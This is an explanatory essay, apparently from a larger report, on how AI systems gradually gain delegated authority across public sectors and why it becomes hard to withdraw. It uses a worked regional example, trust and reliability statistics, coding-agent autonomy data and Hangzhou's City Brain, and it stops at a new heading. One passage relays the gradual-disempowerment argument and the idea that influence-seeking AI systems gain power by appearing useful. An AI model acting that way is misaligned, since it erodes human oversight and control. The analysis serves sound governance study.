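# How AI Systems Accumulate Authority Across Sectors, and Why It Is Hard to Take Back

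## What it means to delegate a sector to an AI system

A sector here means a field of activity with its own operators, equipment and rules, such as electricity supply. An AI system accumulates authority when the people who run a public or commercial service give it one task, find that it does the task well, and then give it more. A grid operator that lets an AI system schedule power stations may next want it to schedule the local water company's pumps, because pumping uses a lot of electricity and the cheapest time to pump depends on the grid. Each step is small and usually reasonable. AI safety and governance researchers ask whether such steps can add up to an arrangement that nobody chose as a whole, and whether people could still undo it.

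### Delegation and withdrawal

Delegation means having a system decide or act on behalf of a person or organisation that remains responsible. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes delegation from merely dividing a job into parts. In this framework, whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility, so somebody has to answer for the outcome. It normally excludes tasks simple enough for an ordinary software subroutine. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people hand work to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps), defines delegation only as the transfer of authority to execute a task. Whether the definition includes responsibility hardly matters for a shopping errand, but it does for a water supply, because the company, not the software, answers to the households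 whose taps run dry.

Withdrawal means taking a delegated function back from the system. Replacing one AI system with another does not count, because no person regains the work. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns people who let software agents use their online accounts, makes revocability part of the definition of delegation, because without it delegation begins to look like handing over the account. But a right to revoke is of little use to an organisation that cannot afford to withdraw. The reversal cost is the one-off cost of withdrawal, including disruption, rehiring, retraining and rebuilding connections. Much of it depends on the fallback, meaning the people, equipment and procedures that can do the work once the system is gone.

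Withdrawing a system's authority is different from switching it off, though the two are easy to confuse. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, points out that different parties may hold these powers, as when a vendor operates a system that acts on a customer's authority. A water company that is such a customer might be entitled to end the delegation but unable to stop the software.

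People also confuse irreversible decisions with irreversible delegations. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) defines irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of reversal, and gives the shutdown of critical infrastructure as an example. A bad pumping schedule does not meet that definition, because an engineer can correct it within the hour. But if an AI system writes every schedule, year after year, that arrangement may still be very hard to end.

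### How scope grows

A system's scope is everything it may decide or do. Scope has three dimensions: the sectors the system covers, the kinds of action it may take in them, and how far it acts without approval. An extension is any increase in scope, whether or not someone decided on it.

Software engineers already write scope down in roughly this way. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a scheme for AI agents' permissions in which a scope can name an action (deleting a document), a resource (medical data) or a combination (editing a budget report). The person delegating can attach a condition, such as limiting the authority to the EU. They can also cap how far the agent may pass its authority down a chain of other agents, or require several people to approve jointly.

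An AI system's scope can grow in one dimension without growing in the others. Suppose a system schedules water pumps, and an engineer must sign each schedule. If the company also lets it set water prices, it gains a new kind of action in the same sector. If the schedules no longer need a signature, it does the same work with less approval. If the city also gives it control of traffic signals, still subject to an engineer's signature, it gains a new sector. Only this last change looks like expansion from outside, so a council that only counts sectors will miss the other two.

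Real systems have equally lopsided profiles, which a single score for "how much authority" would hide. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI agents separately on autonomy, efficacy (roughly, the power to affect their surroundings), goal complexity and generality, and applies the scheme to systems as different as the Go program AlphaGo and a Waymo driverless car. A driverless car chooses every turn without asking anyone but can only drive, while a chatbot without tools can discuss almost any subject but cannot move a file.

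Sometimes an AI system's authority grows without anyone deciding to extend it. AI agents interpret vague instructions in ordinary language, which, as *Babysitting AI Agents* observes, gives them more discretion over the work. An instruction to keep the reservoirs in good shape over the summer leaves the system to decide what counts as good shape and how much irrigation to sacrifice for it. This differs from what *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* calls self-expansion authority, the authority to increase one's own future capacity, permissions or connections without outside approval. The argument below does not require systems to have that authority, because people can make all the extensions themselves, by decision or by neglect.

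### An example region

The running example is an invented region whose AI system takes on electricity in the first year, water in the second, traffic signals in the third and hospital logistics (the movement of supplies, beds and patients) in the fourth. In each sector, the system makes 1,000 decisions a day and saves 6 million a year compared with the old way of working. A total of ten human reviewers check its decisions across all sectors, and that number does not rise as the system takes on more of them.

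| Year | Sector added | System decisions a day | Decisions a day per reviewer | Saving a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Electricity | 1,000 | 100 | 6 million |
| 2 | Water | 2,000 | 200 | 12 million |
| 3 | Traffic signals | 3,000 | 300 | 18 million |
| 4 | Hospital logistics | 4,000 | 400 | 24 million |

These sectors are linked, so decisions in one change conditions in another. Water pumps draw power from the grid, ambulances depend on road junctions, and a hospital can't run without power and water. The figures are deliberately round and don't describe a real place.

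### The argument in six claims

The case for thinking that authority accumulates, and sticks, runs as follows.

1. Good performance earns extension. Operators give more scope to a system with a good record than to one without.
2. Links make the next sector attractive. One system that runs both the grid and the pumps promises gains that two unconnected systems would miss.
3. Gains reinforce the process. The savings from one extension give managers both the money and a reason for the next.
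4. Oversight falls behind. The system's decisions multiply faster than the people who can check them.
5. Each extension raises the reversal cost. Staff leave or lose practice, and other services come to rely on the system's output.
6. Authority granted in small steps therefore becomes hard to take back, even where nobody would have granted the whole of it at once.

Each of these claims could be false even if the others are true. The region's council could be impressed by the grid system's record and still put the water contract out to tender. Traffic signals might gain nothing from sharing a system with the pumps. The treasury could keep the savings, or the region could spend part of each 6 million on ten more reviewers per sector, which would keep each reviewer's load at 100 decisions a day. An operator that has its staff run the plant by hand every month may keep the cost of reversal from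 rising.

Some of these failures would weaken the argument more than others. If gains do not reinforce the process, it slows down, but whatever the region has already delegated stays just as hard to take back. If delegation does not become harder to reverse, the conclusion mostly fails, because the region could end the arrangement whenever it liked, even if it were large and badly checked. Weak oversight supports the conclusion less directly, since people who cannot see a fault have no reason to withdraw.

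*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) compresses the later part of this chain into an equation, adapted from the economist Brian Arthur's model of how technologies lock in:

$$U_A(n_A) = \frac{P_A(n_A)}{C_A} + r\,n_A, \qquad \frac{\partial P_A}{\partial n_A} < 0$$

Here $U_A$ is what one user gains by delegating to AI when $n_A$ others do the same, $P_A$ is the quality of the outcomes, $C_A$ is the effort the process takes, and $r$ is the benefit each user gets from each additional adopter. Under the condition on the right, quality falls as adoption spreads, because errors go undetected and people lose the ability to judge results. If $C_A$ is constant, one more adopter adds $r$ to the gain and subtracts the loss of quality divided by $C_A$. As long as $r$ is larger than the amount subtracted, delegating becomes more attractive while its results get worse.

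The trap depends on the model's assumption that quality falls. If checking kept pace, the condition would not hold and there would be no trap. The equation also describes many separate users, none of whom is responsible for the total. The region, by contrast, has one council, which could in principle work out the total before delegating the next sector.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people may be able to criticise a machine in theory, but too slowly for the criticism to be useful. His example was a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, added that there may be no single point at which everyone agrees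 that things have gone wrong. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguished "decisive" risk, which comes from an abrupt large event, from "accumulative" risk, which comes from smaller disruptions that weaken a society until some trigger brings it down. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, then argued that people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states together, even without AI planning to seize power. The six claims concern a single operator or government that delegates one function at a time to AI, rather than a whole civilisation.

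### What the process is not

When an AI system accumulates authority through delegation, the people in charge of it can approve every extension, and the system may be doing just what they asked, whereas in a sudden seizure of control it acts against them. Kulveit and colleagues hold that societies can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its own local specification. Tests for hostile aims could therefore find none in any of the region's four sectors, and the delegations would be just as hard to reverse. Delegation and seizure can overlap, though. In the second half of Christiano's essay, systems that seek influence gain it early on mostly by being useful, which would look the same from outside as honest good service.

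Gradual delegation is also much harder to find and reverse than a deliberate political grant of sweeping power, though the single grant might well be more reckless. If the example region's council had voted once to put all four sectors under one system, there would be a date, a debate about the combined grant, and a text to repeal. Instead, the region makes four decisions over four years, and nobody ever votes on whether one system should run everything.

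Of these related concepts, ordinary software dependence is the hardest to distinguish from delegation. An old billing program can be ruinously expensive to replace, so being hard to reverse is not unique to AI. But the program has no discretion. It applies rules that people wrote, and nobody has delegated a decision to it. The same is true of a fixed timer at a junction, but not of a system that decides whether an ambulance or three full buses should go first. Many rule-based optimisers with hundreds of settings fall somewhere between the two, and how much discretion they have is a matter of degree.

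### Two hard cases

Suppose that the traffic system cannot change a signal itself. It proposes 1,000 timings a day, and an operator accepts all of them. Its scope is narrow on paper because every action needs approval. But according to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority (effective control over what happens) while managers keep the formal authority to sign. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval protects people only if reviewers have adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse. An operator who stops reading the proposals because she lacks the time has delegated the decisions to the system, even though the procedure still requires her approval and no document records the change.

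Her acceptance rate alone does not prove this, because a careful operator would also accept every timing from a system that made no mistakes. Inserting a few deliberately bad timings and counting how many she rejects would show whether she is checking them. The arrangement still differs from full delegation because she remains at the controls. As long as she remembers how to set the signals herself, the delegation can be withdrawn without rewiring or new staff.

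Suppose instead that the region buys from four vendors, one per sector, and that all four products run on the same underlying AI model. By the definition of scope, no system has extended into a second sector. Counting the systems separately makes sense for withdrawal, because the region can end the water contract and keep the rest. But it misses the risk of a shared failure, since a flaw in the model, or a bad update from its developer, can reach power, water, roads and hospitals on the same day. Switching vendors gives no protection if the new vendor uses the same model. Christiano feared a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems break down together after some local shock, and a common model is one straightforward way this could happen. A buyer in the water company may also trust the model because of its record on the grid, regardless of which vendor sells the product.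 To know how much it has delegated, a region therefore has to list the models its systems use as well as its contracts.

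## Why good performance earns a system more authority

A water company that buys an AI system because the same model has run the grid well is treating it much like a contractor with good references. The first of the six claims, that good performance earns a system more authority, relies on this ordinary reasoning. The reasoning can go wrong if people's trust stops matching what the system can do, or if a good record proves less than they think.

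### How trust follows experience

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on why people rely on machines. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and a person can have one without the other. For example, an operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on.

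Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits. A council that refused to give a proven system any more work could be making the same mistake, so an extension can be reasonable when judged alone.

Even if people trust a system the right amount overall, they may not adjust that trust for particular functions or times. A council might judge the grid system correctly on average and still overrate it during storms or in the month after a software update.

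Lee and See report that trust changes gradually, and that a first-order differential equation describes the change fairly well. In its simplest form, such an equation is

$$\tau\,\frac{dT}{dt} = C - T$$

where $T$ is trust, $C$ is the level that observed performance warrants, and $\tau$ sets how slowly people adjust. If $\tau$ is 60 days, people close about 63% of the gap between $T$ and $C$ in 60 days. If an update makes the system worse overnight, they will go on trusting it too much for weeks. In laboratory work, a time-series equation of this type accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on automation.

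The equation assumes that people keep monitoring the system. But operators can usually judge a system that controls a pump only by letting it control the pump, so their trust grows as they rely on it. They may then check it less often, miss occasional faults, and trust it more. This loop favours giving the system more authority only while failures stay rare or unnoticed. Lee and See found that a system's worst behaviour weighs heavily in people's trust, so one bad blackout could undo the trust built over years of good service.

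In one experiment in their review, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust was a stronger predictor of delegation when participants knew they were dealing with a machine, which suggests that a good record may increase delegation to an AI system even more than to a colleague.

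### What users of a coding agent did

Field evidence comes mostly from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands. By default, the agent at the time asked users to approve each action. Among users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 completed sessions let the agent run on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

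More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work to when it stops. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

This could be growing neglect, where people who have seen the agent succeed stop looking at what it does. Anthropic favours a more charitable interpretation, that experienced users stop approving every step and save their attention for moments when something needs correcting. Its main evidence is the rise in interruptions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the same figures less weight, remarking that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

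The rise from 5% to 9% may also overstate how closely experienced users supervise the work, because turns vary in how much work they contain. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up from June, covered about 400,000 sessions and found that each prompt set off about five actions in a typical novice session and 12 in an expert one. Expertise at a task is different from experience with the tool, but if newcomers resembled the novices and experienced users the experts, 100 turns would contain 500 actions for a newcomer and 1,200 for an experienced user. Experienced users would then interrupt once per 133 actions, compared with once per 100 for newcomers, even though they interrupted a larger share of turns.

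Not every interruption is a caught mistake, either. When the researchers had Claude classify the reasons for human interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. To tell whether experienced users are neglecting supervision or aiming it better, we would need to know what share of harmful actions users caught at each level of experience. If they are neglecting it, that share should fall as experience grows. The study counted interruptions but not the errors that users missed, so it can't show which explanation is right.

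Other explanations are possible. Anthropic notes that some users may simply have been changing a default they disliked, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. There is probably also a selection effect. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions before the study came out on 18 February must have averaged about five a day, and people who distrusted the agent are unlikely to have used it that much. The internal figures could reflect improvements in the agent as much as greater trust among staff.

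Later figures partly support the kinder interpretation. In the June study, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of individual permission prompts, some no doubt out of habit, but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. So users seem to examine the agent's plans more closely than its individual commands. That may work for software, where a user can run the program to see whether it works, but a hospital manager has no such quick test for a plan to move beds.

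Under the August announcement, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in "auto mode" from 14 August 2026. In this mode, an automated check blocks actions that look dangerous and lets the rest through. Users who had already chosen a default keep it, and anyone can switch back. For everyone else, the vendor extended the agent's scope without a decision by the user. Researchers therefore can't treat the share of sessions without manual approval after that date as a sign of how much people trust the agent.

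### What a clean record proves

Suppose that the grid system in the example region has run for 1,000 days without a serious failure, such as a blackout. Let $p$ be the chance of a serious failure on any one day, and assume that it stays constant and that the days are independent. The chance of $n$ clean days in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that the record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

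$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they had not yet seen a particular complication.

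For the grid system, 1,000 clean days give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 1,000 days, or about one failure in 333 days. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000 days, the council would need about 30,000 clean days, or 82 years. Counting the million decisions the system made in those 1,000 days gives the same bound, because 3 failures per million decisions, at 1,000 decisions a day, is 3 per 1,000 days.

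The bound means that a system that fails once every 333 days on average would have only a one in 20 chance of getting through 1,000 days without a failure. It doesn't mean that the council's system is expected to fail that often. The chance of a clean record is 37% for a system that fails once every 1,000 days on average and 90% for one that fails once every 10,000 days. The clean record therefore raises the odds that the council has the more reliable of these last two systems by a factor of only about 2.5.

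Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar result by a Bayesian route. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, the chance of a further failure-free period $t$ after a clean period $t_0$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 clean days, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%.

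More copies of the system provide evidence faster. Ten similar regions could collect 30,000 clean days between them in a little over eight years. But for very rare failures, even thousands of copies aren't enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies being tested, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

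Some statisticians object to relying on the upper bound at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use everything they know and report the full range of uncertainty, because deliberately cautious estimates can backfire when others use them in later decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. If all four sectors in the example region had run side by side for 1,000 clean days, adding their separate bounds would give a regional bound of one failure every 83 days. But the region as a whole would also have had 1,000 clean days, so its bound calculated directly would be one failure every 333 days.

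This is a fair objection, and the council may well be entitled to more confidence than the rule of three allows. But the extra confidence must come from something other than the record. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an engineer who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that its median time to failure is a million hours must more or less believe that figure before testing.

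How much proof the council needs depends on what the system is replacing and how much harm a failure would do. When the council decides about water after one year, the grid record supports a bound of only one failure in 122 days. If the old human schedulers caused a serious failure every 100 days, that bound is good enough to keep the system on the grid. But if a failure could leave hospitals without power for a week, and the council wants fewer than one in 10,000 days, a year without failures is almost no evidence that the system meets that standard.

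Updates weaken the record further. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to become confident it hasn't is to run the repaired software for a long time. If the vendor replaces the model every six months, no version accumulates more than about 180 days without a failure, which supports a bound of only one failure in 60 days. Earlier versions' records provide some evidence about the current one, but nobody has a good way to measure how much.

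### Records from another sector

A system's record shows how it performed in particular surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini argued that engineers could not predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because they had no way to measure how the demands compare. They asked how similar, if at all, software that lands an aircraft automatically is to software that turns a pilot's movements into control signals. One could ask the same about systems used in power stations and at hospital bedsides.

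A council might still feel that three successes out of three must mean something by the time it considers hospital logistics. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a related case, a development method that has worked on every project so far. Starting from ignorance, the expected chance of success after $n$ successes in $n$ trials is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

With three successes, the estimated probability of another is 4/5, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the hospital system falls short. Even this estimate assumes that the sectors are alike in the ways that matter, and the two authors thought the corresponding assumption for software projects was probably optimistic.

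People's trust in one function does not always affect their trust in another. In experiments that Lee and See describe, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But these operators could watch each controller themselves. The water company's buyer has only heard about the grid, and trust that starts from reputation is not checked by direct observation.

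### Records earned under supervision

A record can also fail to transfer within a single sector if people were correcting the system while it earned the record. Two AI systems might each manage a water supply for 1,000 days without a serious failure. System A ran alone, while engineers checked every schedule that System B produced and changed the ones that looked dangerous. Because the records look identical, a council might conclude that B no longer needs the engineers, even though B earned its record with their corrections.

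Let $q$ be the daily chance that the system makes an error that would cause a serious failure if nobody stopped it, and let $c$ be the share of such errors that the engineers catch. The public sees failures at the rate $q(1-c)$, and this is the only quantity that the clean record limits:

$$q(1-c) \lesssim \frac{3}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-c)}$$

For System A, $c$ is zero and the bound is one failure in 333 days. If B's engineers caught 90% of dangerous errors, its clean record is compatible with one such error every 33 days. If they caught 99%, it is compatible with one every three or four days. The better the engineers were at catching errors, the less we can infer from B's clean record about how it would do without them.

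B could still be as good as A, because the engineers may never have had anything to correct. A log of their corrections would help a council find out. If the engineers logged 27 corrections in 1,000 days, and each prevented a serious failure, B on its own would have failed about once every 37 days. If they logged none and missed nothing, B made no such errors, and its record is as strong as A's. Some corrections will have been unnecessary, so the log may make B look worse than it is, but without one a council has little evidence for judging B.

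System A's record of "no serious failure" has its own weakness, because with nobody checking, it may only mean that nobody noticed one. Slow damage to a pipe is less obvious than a blackout. Both councils need to know who was checking for failures. Anthropic's internal figures are more useful than a success rate alone because they include interventions as well as successes. If staff had intervened as often as before, a doubled success rate would have been weaker evidence of how the agent performs with less help.

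Removing the engineers is itself an extension. Good results make it tempting, but it changes the conditions under which the system achieved them.

### Are human operators any different?

People run power grids after a few years in the job, without first having to show 82 years without an accident. If a new engineer has worked 1,000 days without an accident, the rule of three gives the same upper bound on her accident rate as on the machine's. It looks inconsistent to hold the short record against the machine but not the engineer.

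Part of the answer is what the council knows about an engineer before she starts. Lee and See write that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, not because they have tested each one. In statistical terms this is prior information, and the council has a lot of it because generations of engineers have gone through similar training and done similar work. An AI vendor can supply test results and the experience of other customers, but the council has much less reason to expect a new model to resemble the last one than to expect one licensed engineer to resemble another.

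Liability also separates the engineer from the software, though less sharply. An engineer who ignores a warning may lose her licence or face prosecution, which gives her a reason to stop and ask when she is unsure. Software can't be penalised in this way, but a contract can make its vendor pay for failures. That gives the vendor a reason to test carefully beforehand, though it doesn't put a person in the control room who might hesitate when a warning appears.

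The biggest difference is how often errors coincide. Suppose four sectors each have their own operator, and each operator has a one-in-100 chance of misjudging an unusual heatwave. If their errors are independent, all four will misjudge it one time in 100 million. If a single model with the same error rate runs all four sectors, all four could go wrong together one time in 100.

Human errors are not fully independent either. People learn from the same manuals, and hard cases are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in software, where programs that separate teams write for the same task tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Even so, *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that using several versions brings some gain in reliability over using one. Four human operators probably offer some of the same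 protection, though much less than the one-in-100-million figure suggests.

The objection does succeed where the human record is poor. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk if surgeons themselves fail often. Many places can also run the same AI model and pool their results, which they can't do with an engineer. A hundred regions with 1,000 failure-free days each would have 100,000 in total, enough for a bound of one failure in about 33,000 days. But that calculation assumes the regions fail independently. If the danger is a faulty update that reaches all of them on the same morning, all hundred have been through the same 1,000 days of updates, and the bound goes back to one failure in about 333 days.

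## How authority spreads from one sector to the next

A good record on the grid gives the example region's council a reason to trust its AI system, but the council could still leave water to the people who run it now unless something makes water look like the natural next step. Water may be cheap to add because the region has already paid for much of what it needs. The grid system may not work well without control of the pumps. Or the vendor may use its existing customers to get into the water business. Economists and political scientists described all of these patterns before anyone applied them to AI.

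### Costs the region has already paid

Economists speak of economies of scope when it costs less to produce two things together than to produce them separately. In *Economies of Scope* (1981), John Panzar and Robert Willig set out the idea formally. For electricity $E$ and water $W$, the condition is

$$C(E,W) < C(E,0) + C(0,W)$$

where $C$ is the total cost of whatever is in the brackets.

Suppose an AI system for electricity costs 10 million to set up and one for water costs 8 million. Each price includes 4 million for things both sectors could share, such as a data platform, a team of engineers and connections to the weather service. Once the electricity system is running, a council can extend it to water for 4 million or buy a separate water system for 8 million. A rival product would have to be worth 4 million more than the extended system to be the better buy.

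One system doesn't have to end up running both sectors. David Teece pointed out in *Economies of Scope and the Scope of the Enterprise* (1980) that the owner of a shared asset can often rent it to others instead of entering the second business. The grid vendor keeps its advantage if it owns the data platform and the connections. But if the region owns them and lends its engineers to whichever supplier wins, a newcomer also pays only 4 million. The council may therefore have partly decided who will run its water when it signed the electricity contract, before anyone was thinking about water.

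### When one task depends on another

In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), the political scientist Ernst Haas studied how six countries that had pooled their coal and steel industries came to cooperate on much else, a process he called spillover. In *The Political Dynamics of European Economic Integration* (1963), Leon Lindberg described spillover as a chain in which governments can achieve their original goal only by taking a further step, which then creates a need for another. For example, a common market in coal achieves little if railways charge more to carry foreign coal, so the coal and steel authorities had to deal with freight rates.

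In the example region, the water company's pumps draw 30 megawatts at six in the evening, when demand for electricity peaks, and the grid operator starts an expensive gas plant to supply them. The reservoirs hold enough water for the pumps to run at three in the morning instead, but the grid system can only predict the pumps' demand, not reschedule it. Engineers trying to improve the grid further will eventually find that they need to change when the water company runs its pumps.

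That gives them a reason to want the pumping moved to night, but the grid system doesn't have to control the pumps for that to happen. The water company could have its own staff plan a night schedule using the system's price forecast, or the grid operator could charge less for power at night. Either would achieve much of the gain. Direct control matters more when the response must be fast. If a power station fails and the pumps have to stop within seconds, there is no time to call the water company. Even then, the grid system needs only the authority to stop the pumps in an emergency, not authority over the whole schedule.

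European integration also stalled in ways the early theory did not expect. In 1965, President de Gaulle began a boycott of the European Community's Council of Ministers that lasted about seven months. Stanley Hoffmann, in *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966), argued that governments would keep control of matters such as defence and foreign policy, however useful pooling them might be. Haas himself later published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory* (1975).

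In *A Revised Theory of Regional Integration* (1970), Philippe Schmitter kept the idea of spillover but treated it as one of several possible outcomes. Another was "spill-around", in which an organisation takes on more subjects without gaining more authority over any of them. An AI system can grow in the same way if it advises more departments without making decisions for any of them.

Spillover also depends on how strongly the sectors are linked. Pumps use a lot of electricity, but traffic signals use very little, so the needs of the grid can't explain why the region extended AI authority to traffic signals in its third year.

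### Suppliers that follow their users

*Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2011) describes a strategy in which the supplier makes the first move into a new market. A platform is a product that connects groups of users, as an operating system connects software makers with the people who run their programs. The platform's owner enters a neighbouring market by bundling the new function with what its users already have. Microsoft used this strategy against RealNetworks, an early leader in streaming media, when it included its own media player in Windows.

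The grid vendor in the example region could begin with the app households use to check their electricity bills and report power cuts. The same households buy water, so the vendor adds water bills and leak reports to the app at no extra charge, then offers the water company a pump scheduler that works with it. The water company may well take the bundle even if a specialist firm sells a better scheduler, because it would otherwise have to connect the specialist's product to the app itself or ask its customers to use a second app.

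Bundling can work even where the vendor saves nothing by serving both sectors, because it exploits users' reluctance to switch. It should be weaker where the sectors have few users in common, as with traffic signals, which nobody logs in to. The council's purchasing office may still be the vendor's customer in all four sectors, but a few professional buyers can compare offers more carefully than thousands of households can.

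### Hangzhou's City Brain

Hangzhou, in eastern China, has spent ten years extending a system first built to manage traffic. According to *Platform urbanism and the Chinese smart city* (Caprotti and Liu, 2020), the city asked the technology company Alibaba for help with congestion in April 2016, and the resulting platform, City Brain, began operating that October. It used cameras and sensors to adjust the timing of traffic lights, and from 2017 it also used AI. By 2018 it covered 420 square kilometres and 1,300 traffic lights, about a quarter of the crossroads in three districts.

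Most of what is known about City Brain's later spread comes from the Hangzhou government. Its account of a July 2019 conference, *Hangzhou's smart city solution expands application scenarios*, lists parking, medical treatment, housing, tourism, public security and market regulation as new areas. By April 2020, its *Hangzhou City Brain makes life easier* counted 11 major areas and included the health code, a pandemic system that rated residents' risk of infection. Its 2021 video page, *Hangzhou Eye episode 1*, describes the change as going from "easing congestion" to "city management".

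The Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* dates version 3.0 to 31 March 2025. The 2025 version uses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, and its best-known additions are assistants, including a virtual police officer that helps residents with household registration. Caprotti and Liu reported a version 3.0 in June 2020, so the version numbers don't reliably show how much the system has grown.

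Independent research describes City Brain's authority as more modest. For *Urban management in authoritarian China*, Tsai, Lin and Wang (2026) interviewed ten local officials and three scholars between 2020 and 2022. They describe a system that mostly analyses data for other people to act on. A municipal data bureau collects records from city departments, City Brain processes them, and the departments use the results. The table separates what the system controls from what it only informs or makes more convenient.

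| Function | What City Brain does | Kind of authority | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | Sets the timing of signals | Control | Independent research and city claims |
| Traffic police | Sends officers to incidents by phone alert | Control over dispatch | Independent research |
| Bus travel in the pandemic | Passes risk ratings to a travel card, which keeps high-risk passengers off | Control, under officials' rules | Independent research |
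| Parking | Shows drivers free spaces and handles payment | Information and payment | City claims |
| Hospital bills | Lets patients pay once per stay | Payment | City claims |
| Older people living alone | Alerts social workers when electricity use drops sharply | Information | Independent research |
| Geological surveys | Monitors work and issues risk alerts | Information | City claims |

City Brain therefore entered many sectors but took control in few of them, which is close to Schmitter's spill-around. Listing the sectors alone would make it look much more powerful than the evidence supports. The independent studies also have limits, because Caprotti and Liu take many operating details from the press, and Tsai and colleagues say that many of their interviewees were reluctant to discuss sensitive subjects.

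Information can still have serious consequences when somebody acts on it automatically. A taxi driver told Caprotti and Liu that the cameras sometimes misread what drivers did around pedestrians, and that he could lose three licence points and be fined 100 yuan as a result. This is one driver's account, but it describes penalties that the city's publicity about easier parking leaves out.

The health code shows how a connection made for convenience can become a means of control. Hangzhou's citizen card already served as a bus pass, a medical insurance card and a social security card. Once the city linked the health code to it, every swipe also showed the resident's infection status. Tsai and colleagues also describe an abuse in Zhengzhou in June 2022, when officials who feared a run on a troubled bank switched its customers' health codes to red, which meant that they had to stay at home. The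 officials needed no new technology or connection to use a disease-control system for this purpose.

City Brain's spread is easier to establish than its effectiveness. Alibaba declared it a success in 2017 and reported that average travel speeds had risen by 15.3%. China Daily (2018) reported the city's claim that Hangzhou had dropped within a year from the top three to 48th in a ranking of China's most congested cities. Caprotti and Liu cite a later report to a US commission, in which the city fell from fifth to 57th. None of these figures separates the system's effect from that of other changes, such as new metro lines. Guo and Leong's *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou* reports better traffic in pilot areas, but these may not be typical of the city.

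The system spread despite these doubts. Caprotti and Liu found that Alibaba's claims of success helped justify using it elsewhere, and their interviewees said that by the end of 2018 it was running in 15 other Chinese cities and in Kuala Lumpur.

Economies of scope fit Hangzhou best of the mechanisms above. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) puts the cost of the project's sensors, data storage and computing at about 1 billion yuan. The Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou to unlock door for smart traffic management* (2018) describes data from 26 urban management systems as available to the project. Once that money was spent, adding a new use could be fairly cheap. *Analyzing the Adoption Challenges of the Internet of Things (IoT)* (2022) lists even managing vegetable-growing sites among the project's functions, and it's hard to see how dealing with congestion would have required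 that.

There are also signs of spillover. Drivers looking for a space near a hospital add to the traffic, and the city used City Brain to direct them to empty spaces. The city only had to publish information, without giving the system any control over the car parks.

The evidence for envelopment is weaker. Alibaba's workplace app DingTalk and payment service Alipay were part of the health-code team, presumably in part because so many people already used them. But interviewees told Tsai and colleagues that most of the data the city used came from its own departments and affiliated bodies, because company data needed a lot of processing first. City leaders also headed the group that directed the system. Alibaba could propose new uses, but it doesn't seem to have been able to take over a sector by itself.

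### The UAE's plan for half of government

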